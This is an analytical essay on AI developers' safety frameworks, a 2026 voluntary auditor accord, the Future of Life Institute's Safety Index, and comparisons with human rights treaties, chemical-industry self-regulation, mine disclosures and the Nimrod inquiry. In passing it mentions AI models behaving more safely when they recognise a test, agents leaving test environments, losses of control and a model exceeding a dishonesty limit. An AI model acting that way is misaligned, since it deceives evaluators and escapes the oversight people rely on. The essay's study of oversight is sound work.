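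METR didn't consider any of these figures reliable. It still concluded that the model wasn't at OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement, partly because of the general trend in AI abilities and partly because of other test scores that OpenAI had shared. METR may well have been right, but once its own measurement failed, it was relying on the company's data to judge whether the model met a threshold the company had set.

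Outsiders can usefully judge a developer by its own criteria, as xAI's critics did with its limit on dishonesty. This kind of criticism catches a developer that breaks its own rule, but it doesn't help when the rule is so weak that the developer can easily follow it.

### The auditors due by December 31

In *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997), the British accounting scholar Michael Power described how auditing had spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, universities and much else. Auditors couldn't examine everything these organizations did, so they mostly examined the organizations' systems for checking themselves, which Power called the "control of control." An organization that did poor work could still pass by keeping the right records, and outsiders took comfort simply because it had been audited.

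Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are about to hire their own auditors under a voluntary accord they signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of oversight. Each company sets up controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether they work, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

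The outside auditor's job is very close to Power's control of control, but it could still be demanding, depending on how the auditor assesses whether a control works. An auditor could release a test agent inside the company's systems, have it try to escape, and see whether anybody gets an alert. Or it could confirm that the company has a written alert procedure and somebody in charge of it. The accord's terms seem loose enough to allow either. The White House has since described the job more broadly, saying that the companies will hire an auditor "to monitor model safety" (quoted in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

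Each company will choose its own auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor might have helped design the controls it is assessing. Desai runs a firm that sells such audits and would benefit from strict professional standards, but her objection is still serious. The EU code's independence standard for outside evaluators shows that a definition is possible.

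The order of the deadlines is also odd. The companies have until December 31 to hire an auditor, but until January 31, 2027, to set minimum standards for their controls. The standards are internal, so an auditor may begin by checking a company against rules it has only just written. The board committees will also "aim" to meet by January 31. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, so the committees could meet before the auditors have found anything.

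The public may never see what the auditors find, because they will report to the board committees and neither Mascellino nor Stan mentions any duty to publish. An auditor that reports privately can be blunter than one writing for the press, and the directors who read its report have the power to delay a release. But if a company announces only that it has passed an audit, outsiders won't know what the auditor examined or how thoroughly. Desai wants the reports to set out their scope, limits and important findings for customers and regulators as well as boards. The companies could do that without waiting for a law, starting by publishing the auditors' contracts, which would show who can edit the findings.

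## Does one developer's publication raise the standard for others?

Six rival companies are about to hire auditors because the White House persuaded all of them at once. Defenders of safety documents believe that a single developer can sometimes start such a change alone. If one company publishes a framework, people can ask its rivals why they don't have one, and legislators can require one by law. The spread of the documents is easy to trace, but it is harder to show that one company's document caused another's, or that any models became safer as a result.

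### From one framework to twelve

Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, using an idea METR had introduced earlier that year. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. No American law required these early documents, so they are good evidence of imitation, although the British government had also been asking leading developers to describe their safety policies.

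Later that May, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks, and four more joined afterwards. The original deadline was the next summit, which opened in Paris on February 10, 2025. xAI published a draft that day, so the deadline probably mattered. By December 2025, METR counted twelve published frameworks, which left eight of the twenty companies without one on its list. Two of the eight, Mistral and the Chinese company Z.ai, still had none in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

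Some provisions spread much further than others. All twelve companies on METR's list described precautions for releasing a model and some form of accountability, and eleven covered protecting model weights. Only seven wrote that they would try to bring out a model's full abilities during testing. Doing this thoroughly takes skilled staff and time, while a paragraph about accountability commits a company to very little.

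Companies also seem to have borrowed one another's vocabulary. Google DeepMind has "Critical Capability Levels" and Amazon has "Critical Capability Thresholds." Microsoft rates dangers as low, medium, high or critical, the same four levels that OpenAI used in its first framework. Some of the resemblance may instead come from shared advisers such as METR and SaferAI. Although Cohere's framework has a similar form, it is largely about real problems such as insecure code and illegal discrimination, not the catastrophes that Anthropic had in mind.

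### Did companies write a template for the law?

Defenders also argue, more ambitiously, that published frameworks make legislation easier. Once several companies have published them, legislators can require every large developer to do the same, and the companies that already publish them will find it hard to call the requirement impossible. On this view, even a weak or self-interested framework can do a lot of good by leading to a law that binds companies that would never have volunteered.

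California's legislators supported part of this argument in the opening findings of SB 53. They wrote that developers had already voluntarily adopted safety frameworks as an industry best practice, but that not all of them were reporting consistently or fully enough, and concluded that reporting should be mandatory. They clearly wanted the holdouts to catch up, though they might have acted even without the voluntary frameworks.

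The law's structure also resembles what companies had already promised and done. In Seoul, companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless they took adequate precautions. SB 53 requires a developer to describe the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous abilities, and allows for "multiple-tiered thresholds," which OpenAI and others already had.

However, California's legislators applied the companies' procedure to much smaller catastrophes than the companies were worried about. OpenAI's framework is meant to prevent harms that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. California's threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

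Similar wording can't always show who copied whom. In August 2025, xAI wrote a framework about events causing more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Legislators were already debating SB 53, which had not yet become law, so xAI may have taken its figures from pending legislation.

The copying between states is easier to see. According to the institute's comparison, New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, use California's definition of catastrophic risk. Illinois also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they are complying, a requirement that California had dropped. A law can therefore in turn become a template for other laws, including stricter ones.

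But laws based on voluntary documents can also inherit their weaknesses. SB 53 lets developers choose their own thresholds and responses, just as the voluntary frameworks did. The EU code is stricter and calls for measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, even though many companies' own thresholds were too vague to measure.

### What happened after Grok 4?

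The best-documented case of pressure between developers began on July 9, 2025, when Elon Musk unveiled xAI's Grok 4 in a livestream. Musk and his researchers presented the model's benchmark scores and had it solve an advanced math problem (Axios, *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"*, 2025), but xAI published no system card.

Researchers at two rival companies objected when xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report. Futurism's *Ring The Alarm* reports that Boaz Barak of OpenAI named Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and China's DeepSeek as companies that usually publish such reports. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called it "reckless" that xAI had launched the model "without any documentation of their safety testing." About a week after the launch, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) described system cards as an industry standard and contrasted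 their absence with Musk's own warnings about AI.

Barak and Marks were accusing xAI of breaking a custom, since no American law yet required a card. The custom existed only because other companies had been publishing cards for years. Both men worked for competitors, though, and their criticism implied that companies followed the custom more consistently than they did. OpenAI had declined to publish a card for GPT-4.1, saying it wasn't a frontier model, and Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro that spring without one.

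On August 20, six weeks after the launch, xAI published a model card for Grok 4 and a finished version of its safety framework. The criticism may have prompted this, but xAI had other reasons to publish. It had said in February that it planned to update its draft framework within three months, so the new version was overdue. At the end of July, it had also announced that it would sign the safety chapter of the EU code. These reasons explain the framework better than the card, because the February plan concerned only the framework and the EU code mainly requires reports to regulators. The card looks more like a response to critics.

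A card that came out six weeks late couldn't have helped anyone decide whether to use the model at launch. But xAI did publish cards for later models, starting the following week with Grok Code Fast 1. That card reported a dishonesty rate well above the company's own limit. xAI may have published the rate because its rivals customarily publish model cards, but it released the model anyway.

### Are the other developers catching up?

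The AI Safety Index is a rough way to check whether developers with weaker practices are catching up with the leaders. The Future of Life Institute first published it in December 2024. For each edition, the institute collects public evidence and surveys the companies. A panel of outside experts then grades each company in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for AI that could escape human control), governance, and information sharing. The experts grade companies against fixed descriptions of good practice rather than against each other, but they decide for themselves how much weight to give each piece of evidence. The institute averages the experts' grades in each area, then averages the area grades.

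The table gives the overall grades from the July 2025, December 2025, and July 2026 editions of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*. The numbers use the American grade scale, on which an A is worth 4 and a C is worth 2.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
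| Meta | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | not graded | not graded | F (0.33) |

(The text of the latest edition gives OpenAI a C+, but its tables give a C. The C fits the way the institute converts scores elsewhere, which is to round down.)

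Seven companies appear in all three editions. The top three averaged 1.35 points more than the other four in July 2025. The gap narrowed to 1.25 in December and widened to 1.49 in July 2026. Meta has improved, but the other four as a group haven't caught up.

Small movements in these scores mean very little because the criteria kept changing. The number of indicators grew from 33 to 35 to 37. In December 2025, the institute replaced two one-off tests of how well models resist attack with benchmarks it could run on new models. It also added three indicators for voluntary commitments and moved lobbying from governance to information sharing. In 2026, it added indicators for military use and for how companies respond to major incidents, which could lower a company's grade even if its safety framework had not changed. The panel also went from six members to eight and then seven.

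The panel may also have become more generous and then stricter again. Six of the seven companies got higher grades for risk assessment in December 2025 than in July. DeepSeek rose from an F to a D even though the institute was still urging it to start publishing system cards and basic evaluations, so xAI's identical rise may not have been a reward for finally publishing test results. In 2026, grades in this area fell for six of the eight companies.

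The institute is an advocacy group that wants stronger action against catastrophic risks, and Axios notes that several panel members share its concerns. One of them, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, which sponsored SB 53. Mistral objects that the Index penalizes companies for releasing model weights openly, even though their customers can then add their own safety controls. These are good reasons not to treat a C+ as a measurement, but they matter less for factual findings, such as which companies have published a framework.

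Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies, though he has an obvious interest in believing that. The number of companies answering the survey rose from three of seven in the first half of 2025 to five of nine in 2026. Anthropic and Google DeepMind started answering in between, while xAI stopped.

Whistleblowing policies may be an example of one company following another. In July 2025, OpenAI was the only company in the Index that had published its full policy, which it did only after journalists reported on its restrictive non-disparagement clauses. The institute urged Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to do the same. By December, Anthropic had promised to publish its policy soon, and by the 2026 edition it had published it. Google DeepMind and Meta had disclosed some details without publishing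 full policies.

The law was also changing, and since January 2026 SB 53 has required large developers to give employees an anonymous way to report dangers. That gives Anthropic a legal reason to have such a policy but not to publish it, so OpenAI's example or the institute's request probably had some influence. The reviewers found that even the leading companies' policies scored close to zero on standards for investigating a complaint, the part an employee with a serious concern would most depend on.

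By June 2026, American developers had been publishing frameworks for almost three years, but the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai had not published their own. This suggests that a rival's example may not be enough to make a developer publish, though the comparison is imperfect. Companies in China pay more attention to government standards than to voluntary promises, and all three have signed a Chinese set of safety commitments.

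### Can a standard spread downward?

If a careful developer can raise the standard for others, it can presumably also lower it by weakening its own commitments. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. In the detailed findings, one reviewer judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board." The institute's summary attributes this view to reviewers in general, and Axios attributes it to the panel, which makes it sound more like a consensus than it was.

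The dates don't support the idea that Anthropic went first and the others followed. OpenAI added its clause about less careful competitors in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic gave up its unilateral pause. Meta loosened its rule on releasing high-risk models later, in April 2026, but the timing alone can't show that Anthropic's decision influenced Meta's. Meta had also changed the leadership of its AI work, and it added dozens of new commitments in the same revision.

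Anthropic's retreat could still have lowered the standard in a way the dates wouldn't show. An employee at another company who wanted a firm promise to pause could cite Anthropic's before February 2026, but a manager who doesn't want one can now cite Anthropic's explanation of why pausing alone wouldn't help.

When developers make safety promises that depend on competitors, one company's weaker safeguards can also lead others to weaken theirs. Suppose three developers all have safeguards worth 8 out of 10, and one cuts its safeguards to 3. If the other two have promised to stay at 8 regardless, the average falls to about 6.3. If they have promised only to stay one point above the least careful company, they can drop to 4, and the average falls to about 3.7. OpenAI's actual clause is stricter, since it also limits how much the overall danger can rise. Conditional promises can also strengthen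 safeguards. Anthropic has promised in some circumstances to match its competitors' precautions, so if they improve, it could have to improve too.

Developers seem to be settling on a similar view of pauses. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced within days of each other that they wanted the option to slow or pause the most advanced AI work. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has also said he would back a pause, but no company has offered to go first. According to the institute, a pause depends on well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time under terms that everyone can verify.

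In August, after the institute had finished collecting evidence, OpenAI slowed its own work without waiting for such an agreement. The Hugging Face break-in probably influenced that decision more than any industry norm did. But the slowdown shows that a company can make a weaker promise and still take a precaution that holds back its own work when it is worried enough.

### More documents, or safer models?

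Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C in July 2025 to C+ in December and B- in July 2026, even though the company dropped its best-known promise, a commitment to pause, during that period. The reviewers were unhappy about this but still judged Anthropic's framework the most detailed. A framework can become more complete while committing the company to less in an emergency.

Companies with published safety frameworks vary widely in how well they protect their models. In July 2026, the research organization FAR.AI estimated what it would cost an attacker to reliably get past the safeguards of four models and obtain help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held up, while xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300, even though Google's safety framework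 is much more thorough than xAI's.

Some costly practices have not spread. One is the human uplift trial, which measures how much better people perform a dangerous task, or a harmless substitute for it, with help from an AI model. In July 2025, Anthropic was the only company in the Index that had run one for its flagship model, and that trial covered biological weapons. By December, the institute noted that Anthropic had left such a trial out of its latest assessment. In 2026, it found that no company, including Anthropic, had run one for the flagship models it examined.

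The reviewers also credited Meta with running more tests in 2026 than before, both internally and with outsiders. That is a real improvement, more than a longer document. But Meta was also preparing for new laws at the time, so its rivals' example may not be the cause.

Until 2026, no American law required developers to publish anything about catastrophic risks, and the leading companies could easily have released their models with little more than a list of benchmark scores. If they had, xAI's launch of Grok 4 would have looked normal, and California's legislators would have had no existing practice to make mandatory.

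The custom of publishing doesn't determine how much a company should publish, though. If a leading developer puts a little less into each new report, its rivals can put less into theirs and still match it. Anthropic's and Google's reports have mostly grown longer, but Google's brief summary for Gemini 3.1 Pro shows how easily a company can go back to publishing less.

FAR.AI has proposed a way to spread the safeguards themselves. Along with its test results, it published a minimum standard consisting only of defenses that developers already use in their products. A company that falls short can't plausibly call the standard technically impossible, because its competitors already meet parts of it. FAR.AI can't make anyone adopt the standard, but legislators could require the same defenses, as California did with the frameworks.

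## What happened when promises were made for appearance in other fields?

We can't observe how Anthropic would have behaved over the past three years without a published safety policy, and the developers that publish nothing differ from the leaders in many other ways. Researchers in some other fields have had better comparisons. They could compare the behavior of governments that ratified human rights treaties to look respectable with that of governments that stayed out, and the behavior of chemical companies that joined a safety program to repair their industry's reputation with that of competitors that didn't join.

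### Governments that promised not to torture

During the last quarter of the twentieth century, governments ratified more and more human rights treaties, and the share of governments that repressed their people also grew. Iraq had ratified five of the six main treaties by 1994, when Amnesty International described repression there as extreme and systematic.

Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, tested whether ratifying human rights treaties made a difference in 153 countries from 1976 to 1999. They graded each country's repression every year on a five-point scale, using mainly the US State Department's reports on political murder, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment. They then compared countries that had ratified many treaties with countries that had ratified few, allowing for wealth, trade, population, democracy and past repression. They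 also counted how many international nongovernmental organizations each country's citizens belonged to, as a measure of its links to outside organizations.

Countries with more treaties tended to be more repressive, while those with more links to these organizations tended to be less repressive. The table gives the estimated chance that an otherwise average country practiced "widespread" repression, the middle grade on the scale.

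| Country | No treaties ratified | All six ratified |
|---|---|---|
| Autocracy, no links to outside organizations | 32% | 46% |
| Autocracy, strong links | 24% | 37% |
| Democracy, no links | 21% | 33% |
| Democracy, strong links | 14% | 26% |

Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui call this a "paradox of empty promises." The human rights treaties had no real penalties, so a repressive government could ratify them for the prestige and then use them to deflect criticism. But once most governments had endorsed human rights on paper, activists could shame the ones that violated them. Defenders of AI safety documents similarly argue that even an insincere promise gives critics something to use.

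The statistics support only part of that theory. Ratifying all six treaties is associated with a 14-point rise in an autocracy's chance of widespread repression if it has no outside links, and a 13-point rise if it has strong ones. These similar figures give no sign that activists turned the treaties to their advantage, but the model couldn't have detected it if they had, because it estimated the effects of treaties and outside links separately without testing whether each changed the other. Countries with strong links did better whether or not they had ratified any treaties. This is decent evidence that organized outsiders help, but it doesn't show that they needed the treaties to do so.

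It's also unclear whether the treaties made anything worse. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui acknowledge that ratification may have encouraged repression, or may have failed to stop governments that were already becoming more brutal. When they allowed for worldwide changes from year to year, the connection between treaties and repression was no longer statistically significant.

Another possibility is that ratifying a treaty attracts closer scrutiny, which makes a government look worse. To check, Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui measured the length of the torture sections in State Department reports on 14 countries that had ratified the convention against torture. They saw no systematic increase in reporting. But in their figures, the section was longer about three years after ratification than three years before it in 11 of the 14 countries, and the average length rose from 256 words to 551. The reports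 may have been growing for every country, but some of the apparent harm could still come from better reporting, just as an AI developer that publishes more can look more dangerous than one that publishes little.

The political scientist Beth Simmons reached a more hopeful conclusion in her 2009 book *Mobilizing for Human Rights*. She found that ratifying human rights treaties improved governments' conduct on average, especially in countries that were neither stable democracies nor stable autocracies. In *Reflections on Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2012), she explains that citizens need both a motive and a means to demand what their government has promised. People in a stable democracy already have most of the rights in the treaties, so they have little reason to organize. People under a secure dictator have strong reasons to organize but almost no chance of succeeding. Treaties matter most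 in countries between these extremes, such as those emerging from dictatorship, where people want the rights and have some hope of getting them.

Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui calculated their figures for democracies and autocracies from a single model that gave treaties the same underlying effect everywhere. The consistency they thought remarkable comes mostly from that assumption, so it is weak evidence against Simmons.

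Simmons also ran an experiment to test the effect of knowing about the promise. Between 2005 and 2011, she asked well-informed people in the United States and Colombia whether their government should limit psychological abuse of detainees, even if this made it harder to collect intelligence. A random half also read that the convention against torture outlaws such abuse and that their country had ratified it. This was the only difference between the two groups. The results suggested that people who know about a commitment hold their government to it, though a change in opinion does not show that interrogators would behave differently.

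### Chemical companies that promised to be careful

In the 1980s, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the chemical industry as a whole fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. The industry's trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a program that every member had to join.

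Responsible Care resembled today's AI safety frameworks in several ways. Members accepted more than 100 management practices but chose their own targets. They had to work on reducing their waste, for instance, but not by any particular amount. Each company assessed its own progress in an annual report signed by its chief executive. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the program, but it expelled nobody for the first several years.

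In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox compared members of the program with nonmembers, using data on 3,606 chemical facilities from 1987 to 1996. American factories above a certain size must report their toxic chemical emissions to the government, so the records predated the program and included companies that never joined. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by how poisonous it was and compared each facility's emissions with what they would expect for its size and type of product.

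Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to be members. After the program began, members improved no faster than nonmembers, and by some measures more slowly, though the difference wasn't statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for permanent differences between companies. The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by almost half, so a typical member could have truthfully advertised a big improvement since joining, even though nonmembers were improving at least as fast.

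Companies may join Responsible Care because they expect trouble cutting their pollution, which would make the comparison unfair to the program. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to solve this by looking at each company's other plants. If regulators press a company to clean up a plant in New Jersey, the company has more to gain from joining, and joining also enrolls its plant in Louisiana. The pressure in New Jersey shouldn't directly affect pollution in Louisiana, so a change there is more likely to be due to the program.

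In data on 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, they found no reduction in pollution per employee from membership. In several versions of the analysis, membership raised air pollution by 7 to 9 percent, enough to cancel more than a year of the industry's average progress. The raw figures gave the opposite impression, because members' air pollution per employee fell by 11.8 percent a year during the 1990s, while nonmembers' fell by 2.6 percent.

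The program did better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, used a similar method on 2,963 plants and found that membership made accidents less likely. Given their findings on pollution, they had no reason to flatter the program. A company suffers when its plant explodes, but it can release permitted amounts of a chemical for years with little harm to itself. Responsible Care may have helped companies do what they already wanted to do, without persuading them to bear costs for other people's benefit.

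The program also seems to have protected its members from the effects of one another's accidents. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King studied how an accident at one chemical company hurt others in the industry. This spillover grew after a major crisis and shrank once the industry set up its self-regulatory body. If members really were having fewer accidents, outsiders had some reason to relax. But members got this protection whether or not they had cut their pollution, and skeptics expect AI developers to get roughly the same from a well-written system card.

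### Who has to be watching?

King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the American nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the scholar Joseph Rees credits with making reactors safer. Like Responsible Care, the institute belongs to the industry it oversees, but a government regulator backs it. The institute twice gave its assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which did its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders," people outside the industry who can tell how well each company is doing.

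Outside certification alone may not be enough to improve safety. The chemical industry made it compulsory for Responsible Care members in 2005. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic compared members and nonmembers before and after the change, using data on 1,136 facilities from 1996 to 2010. They found no statistically significant effect on how often accidents happened or how serious they were. Accidents are uncommon, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. Still, the finding is a reason for caution about relying on the auditors that six AI companies are about to hire.

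Regular government surveillance looks more promising. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had committed to policing themselves. Those that had committed were more likely to follow through if regulators kept a close watch on them and their competitors. They were also more likely to do so if they had committed without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through.

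The finding about threats may be compatible with King and Lenox's view that sanctions are necessary, although the two seem to conflict. A manager who signs a pledge to escape a particular penalty has what he wanted as soon as he signs, while one who volunteers under regular inspection still has to worry about the next visit. Volunteers may also be more conscientious to begin with, which no study of this kind can completely rule out. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can't replace ordinary enforcement.

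Customers can also help monitor companies. Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, studied companies in China that all had an international management certificate. Their compliance with the standard depended partly on what their customers wanted, how closely the customers monitored them, and whether the companies expected customers to punish them for falling short. A buyer who checked only for the certificate would therefore have learned very little about how well a company complied.

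### Safety records in front of investors

Mine safety disclosures, a much simpler kind of document, had clearer benefits. The Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 American financial reform law, requires mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports. The records were already public, so the law only put them where investors would see them.

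Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017) compared mines whose owners had to make these disclosures with mines whose owners didn't. In one version of the study, the disclosures were associated with a fall of about 11 percent in both injuries and inspectors' citations for safety violations. Woody, in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*, describes another version, covering 151 mine owners, in which the fall in injuries was 13 percent. Productivity also fell, which is a drawback but suggests that the companies changed how they worked, since better paperwork alone wouldn't have slowed down the mining.

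Investors did react to bad news. *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, an earlier version of the study, found that a company lost an average of 0.39 percent of its value when it disclosed an imminent danger order, which inspectors issue when miners are at immediate risk. For a company worth $5 billion, that would be $19.5 million.

The mine owners had made no promise, and they had little control over what the reports contained. Government inspectors decided when to issue a citation. A citation meant much the same thing at every mine, so an investor could compare two companies without knowing anything about ventilation or explosives. For a system card, by contrast, the developer usually chooses the test, runs it and interprets the result.

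Companies have more room to mislead when they choose what to report. In *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure* (2016), Christopher Marquis, Michael Toffel and Yanhua Zhou looked for public companies around the world that reported many of their milder environmental effects while leaving out the worst ones. The most damaging companies were less likely to do this, especially in countries where they faced more scrutiny. This is encouraging for AI, because the developers with the most capable models also get the most attention.

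Scrutiny can backfire, however. In *Greenwash* (2011), the economists Thomas Lyon and John Maxwell modeled a company that knows more about its environmental record than the public does, and an activist who may investigate and punish it for publishing only the good parts. In the model, some companies respond to this threat by publishing less.

The same thing could happen to an AI developer with one reassuring test result and one worrying one. Suppose it would gain $10 million in goodwill by publishing only the good result and lose $5 million by publishing both. With no critics around, it publishes only the good one. If critics have a 50 percent chance of exposing the omission, and exposure would cost the developer $40 million, publishing only the good result loses it $10 million on average, so it publishes nothing. The critics have prevented a misleading report, but readers also miss a true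 result. If customers or regulators made publishing nothing cost $8 million, the developer would do best to publish both.

Critics punish a half-truth more heavily than silence, so they push companies toward silence. This differs from the problem in disclosure theory, where readers eventually realize that silence is hiding something. A law that sets a minimum for what every developer must publish would reduce the risk of companies staying silent.

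### A safety case that missed the fire

On September 2, 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance plane caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refueling in midair, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, which its manufacturer BAE Systems had finished the year before. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave examined the safety case at length in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) and called it "a lamentable job from start to finish."

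The safety case was the best chance in decades to notice the danger that fuel could reach a very hot pipe. But the people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for some 30 years, and they treated the work as documenting what they already believed. BAE left a large share of the hazards unresolved and didn't make this clear to its customer, the Ministry of Defence. Neither the ministry's team nor QinetiQ, the company it was paying for independent advice, checked the work properly.

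This disaster shows that a safety case can fail even when the law, an expert author and an independent adviser are all in place. Nobody needed to lie about the fuel pipe, because people who had settled on a conclusion found arguments for it, as in the experiments on accountability. But one disaster with no comparison group can't show how often safety cases fail, and people hold inquiries into the ones that fail much more often than into the ones that work.

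An AI developer could make the same mistake by assuming that a new model is safe because its previous models caused no catastrophe. That record is weak evidence about a model with new abilities. Developers could already adopt Haddon-Cave's suggestion to call safety cases "risk cases", so that the people writing them look for danger instead of trying to prove its absence. He also wanted the documents to be short and easy to understand.

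### Which of these conditions do AI developers face?

AI developers have organized critics, such as the Midas Project and the Future of Life Institute. In Simmons's terms, these critics have a strong motive but limited means. Simmons cites research linking specific treaty commitments to many more human rights cases in national courts, but neither California's safety law nor New York's lets private citizens sue over a broken safety framework.

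The people at risk from AI are also harder to organize than the families of political prisoners, who know who they are and what they have lost. A catastrophe caused by AI could hurt almost anyone, so no group has a special reason to read the documents. Employees may be the best substitute, since they know how the company works and SB 53 protects them if they report a danger.

Surveillance of AI companies is uneven. Europe's AI Office has enforcement powers, while California doesn't require audits. Most outside evaluators still work by invitation, whereas a mine inspector can show up without one. Short and Toffel's finding about poor compliers suggests that voluntary commitments will do least at the companies with the worst records, and xAI's treatment of its own dishonesty limit fits that pattern.

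The biggest gap is the lack of numbers that can be compared across companies. FAR.AI's estimates of what it costs to break through each company's safeguards are probably the closest thing to a mine citation, because an outsider measures the same thing for every developer. Regulators could ask for other comparable measures. Anthropic has begun filing reports for investors, and Google, Meta and Nvidia have done so for years. A rule like the one for mines could require AI companies to include a count of serious incidents in those reports, using the same definition. OpenAI's count of about 80 losses of control would be far more informative if readers could compare it with its rivals' counts.

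Investors could also impose a much larger penalty than California can. If a company worth $500 billion lost the same 0.39 percent of its value that mine owners lost after an imminent danger order, it would lose almost $2 billion. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. But AI investors might not react the same way. Some might take an alarming incident as a sign of a powerful model and buy more shares.

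### Where the comparison breaks down

A government can't rewrite a treaty it has ratified. It can attach reservations or withdraw, but the text stays the same, and activists can quote it for decades. The chemical companies likewise joined a program that belonged to their whole industry. An AI developer writes its own promise and can replace it, as Anthropic did, and its critics then have to start again. So activists may find an empty promise harder to use in AI than the evidence from other fields suggests.

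With so few AI developers, researchers would struggle to detect whether better documents reduce harm. King and Lenox had data on thousands of facilities, and their model still explained very little of the variation in how fast companies improved. Suppose the dozen or so AI companies with published frameworks have ten serious incidents in total in a year, and better documents would reduce that by 13 percent, the larger estimate for injuries at the mines. That would be about one fewer incident, too small a change to distinguish from chance.

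Having few companies could make the safety problem easier, though. King and Lenox note that the nuclear institute dealt with a smaller group than Responsible Care did. Similarly, a handful of inspectors could get to know every leading AI developer well. But government regulation also limited economic competition between nuclear operators, so a reactor owner that closed for repairs didn't have to fear permanently losing customers to a rival. An AI company that pauses may fall behind within weeks.

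King and Lenox measured emissions partly because accidents happen too seldom to show how well a chemical company is run. AI researchers would likewise need to count something that happens often, such as agents leaving their test environments or users getting past a filter, but these events may not predict the worst outcomes. A company could become very good at stopping ordinary misuse and still fail to notice a model that was working against it. Measurement is also harder for AI than for chemicals, because a model that recognizes a test may behave more safely during it.

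The measurements also change too fast to compare over time. King and Lenox counted only the 246 chemicals that factories had reported consistently for a decade, so a pound of arsenic counted the same in 1996 as in 1987. By contrast, xAI has modified its honesty test, and Anthropic's models have passed most of its quick biology tests. Regulators would have to keep running some old tests alongside the new ones, even after the old ones had become easy, to know whether a better score meant a safer model.

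People in these other fields learned a great deal from disasters. Bhopal led to Responsible Care, and Haddon-Cave could explain what was wrong with the Nimrod's safety case because investigators knew where the fire had started. An AI catastrophe might be too large for anyone to learn from, which makes smaller failures especially valuable. But the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face break-in left out OpenAI's safeguards, which a Nimrod-style inquiry would have examined first.
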